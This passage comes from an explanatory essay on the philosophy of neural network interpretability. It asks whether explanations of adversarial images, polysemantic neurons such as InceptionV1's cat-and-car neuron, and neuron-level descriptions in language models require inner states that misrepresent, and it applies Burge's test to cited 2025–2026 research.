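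This explanation does not require any state between the image and the answer to misrepresent anything. The altered picture really does contain the faint pattern typical of dogs that the network responds to, and only the answer is false. Zhou and Firestone's explanation would require misrepresentation, because a network that takes a picture of a cat to *be* a picture of a dog is wrong about the picture. But their evidence is about what people can guess, and it does not identify a state inside the network that misrepresents the picture in this way.

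### What researchers say about neurons

For years, a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 was a famous example of why networks are hard to understand, because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks combine unrelated concepts in a single neuron when they run out of neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

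This case is much like that of the faces with the same mouth. If the neuron represents cats, its response to a car is an error, but if it represents V shapes, its responses to cats and cars are both correct. Cammarata makes the neuron easier to understand by describing it in a way that leaves no error to explain.

Researchers disagree about how far his view extends. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that Cammarata thinks about 90% of neurons' "poles" have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Chris Potts of Stanford, cited in *Media Monitor*, considers the essay little more than a hunch. The dispute is about whether people can find a short description of what neurons do, although the word "job" might suggest a standard that a neuron can fall short of.

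*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, evaluates a description of a neuron partly by how well it predicts when the neuron fires. Accuracy here is a property of the description. If a neuron described as responding to Colorado also fires for tornadoes, researchers can improve the description without saying that the neuron mistook a tornado for Colorado. The paper describes one Colorado neuron as having "a rare Tornado mode".

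Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, also look at what each neuron contributes to a language model's output. One neuron, for example, adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the Gospel writer John. Shone and Dunlap test such claims by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. These results are evidence that a neuron's output carries information and that the model uses it, but not that the output is accurate. If the neuron added "John" when someone asked who wrote the second Gospel, it would push the model towards a wrong answer, but "adds John" would still correctly describe what the neuron did.

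*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) measures how accurately neurons detect harmful text. They generally do better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A neuron that misses harmful text has made an error as a detector, but that standard comes from the people who want to find such text. The neuron may be doing exactly what the model needs, so the miss need not explain any failure of the model.

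### Explanations that depend on error

Misrepresentation is more useful for explaining why a network fails at its own task. Baker and colleagues count *misuse* as one kind of misrepresentation, in which a state contains the right information but the rest of the system handles it badly. Experiments could distinguish this from an error in the state itself. If the network gets the disc's width wrong but reach right across many pictures, its distance state is probably fine, and the fault lies in how it calculates width. If both answers are wrong and changing the distance state corrects both, the error is more likely in that state. Someone who refused to call any inner state right or wrong would have to draw this distinction another way.

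Harding's explanation of BERT's error would pass the same test if changing BERT's state for "waltzes" from verb to noun made it accept the sentence and also corrected other answers that depend on the word being a noun. This case is imagined, like the disc, but Geiger and colleagues cite a real one that comes close. Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that locating an algorithm's variables inside a language model helps predict how the model will do on variants of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency is unfamiliar. Roughly, the model answers correctly when it has matched the new input to the right algorithm among those it already uses. This explains the model's success by whether it has treated the input as what it is, but does not show that one inaccurate state causes several errors.

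By Burge's test, most current explanations of networks do not need to assign accuracy conditions to inner states. Explanations based on probes and similarity measures rely only on the information those states carry. Descriptions of what neurons do, and the explanation of adversarial images by faint patterns, also rely on how the network uses that information. An explanation of failure passes the test when one inaccurate state accounts for several wrong answers and correcting that state fixes them all, but the clearest examples so far are hypothetical.
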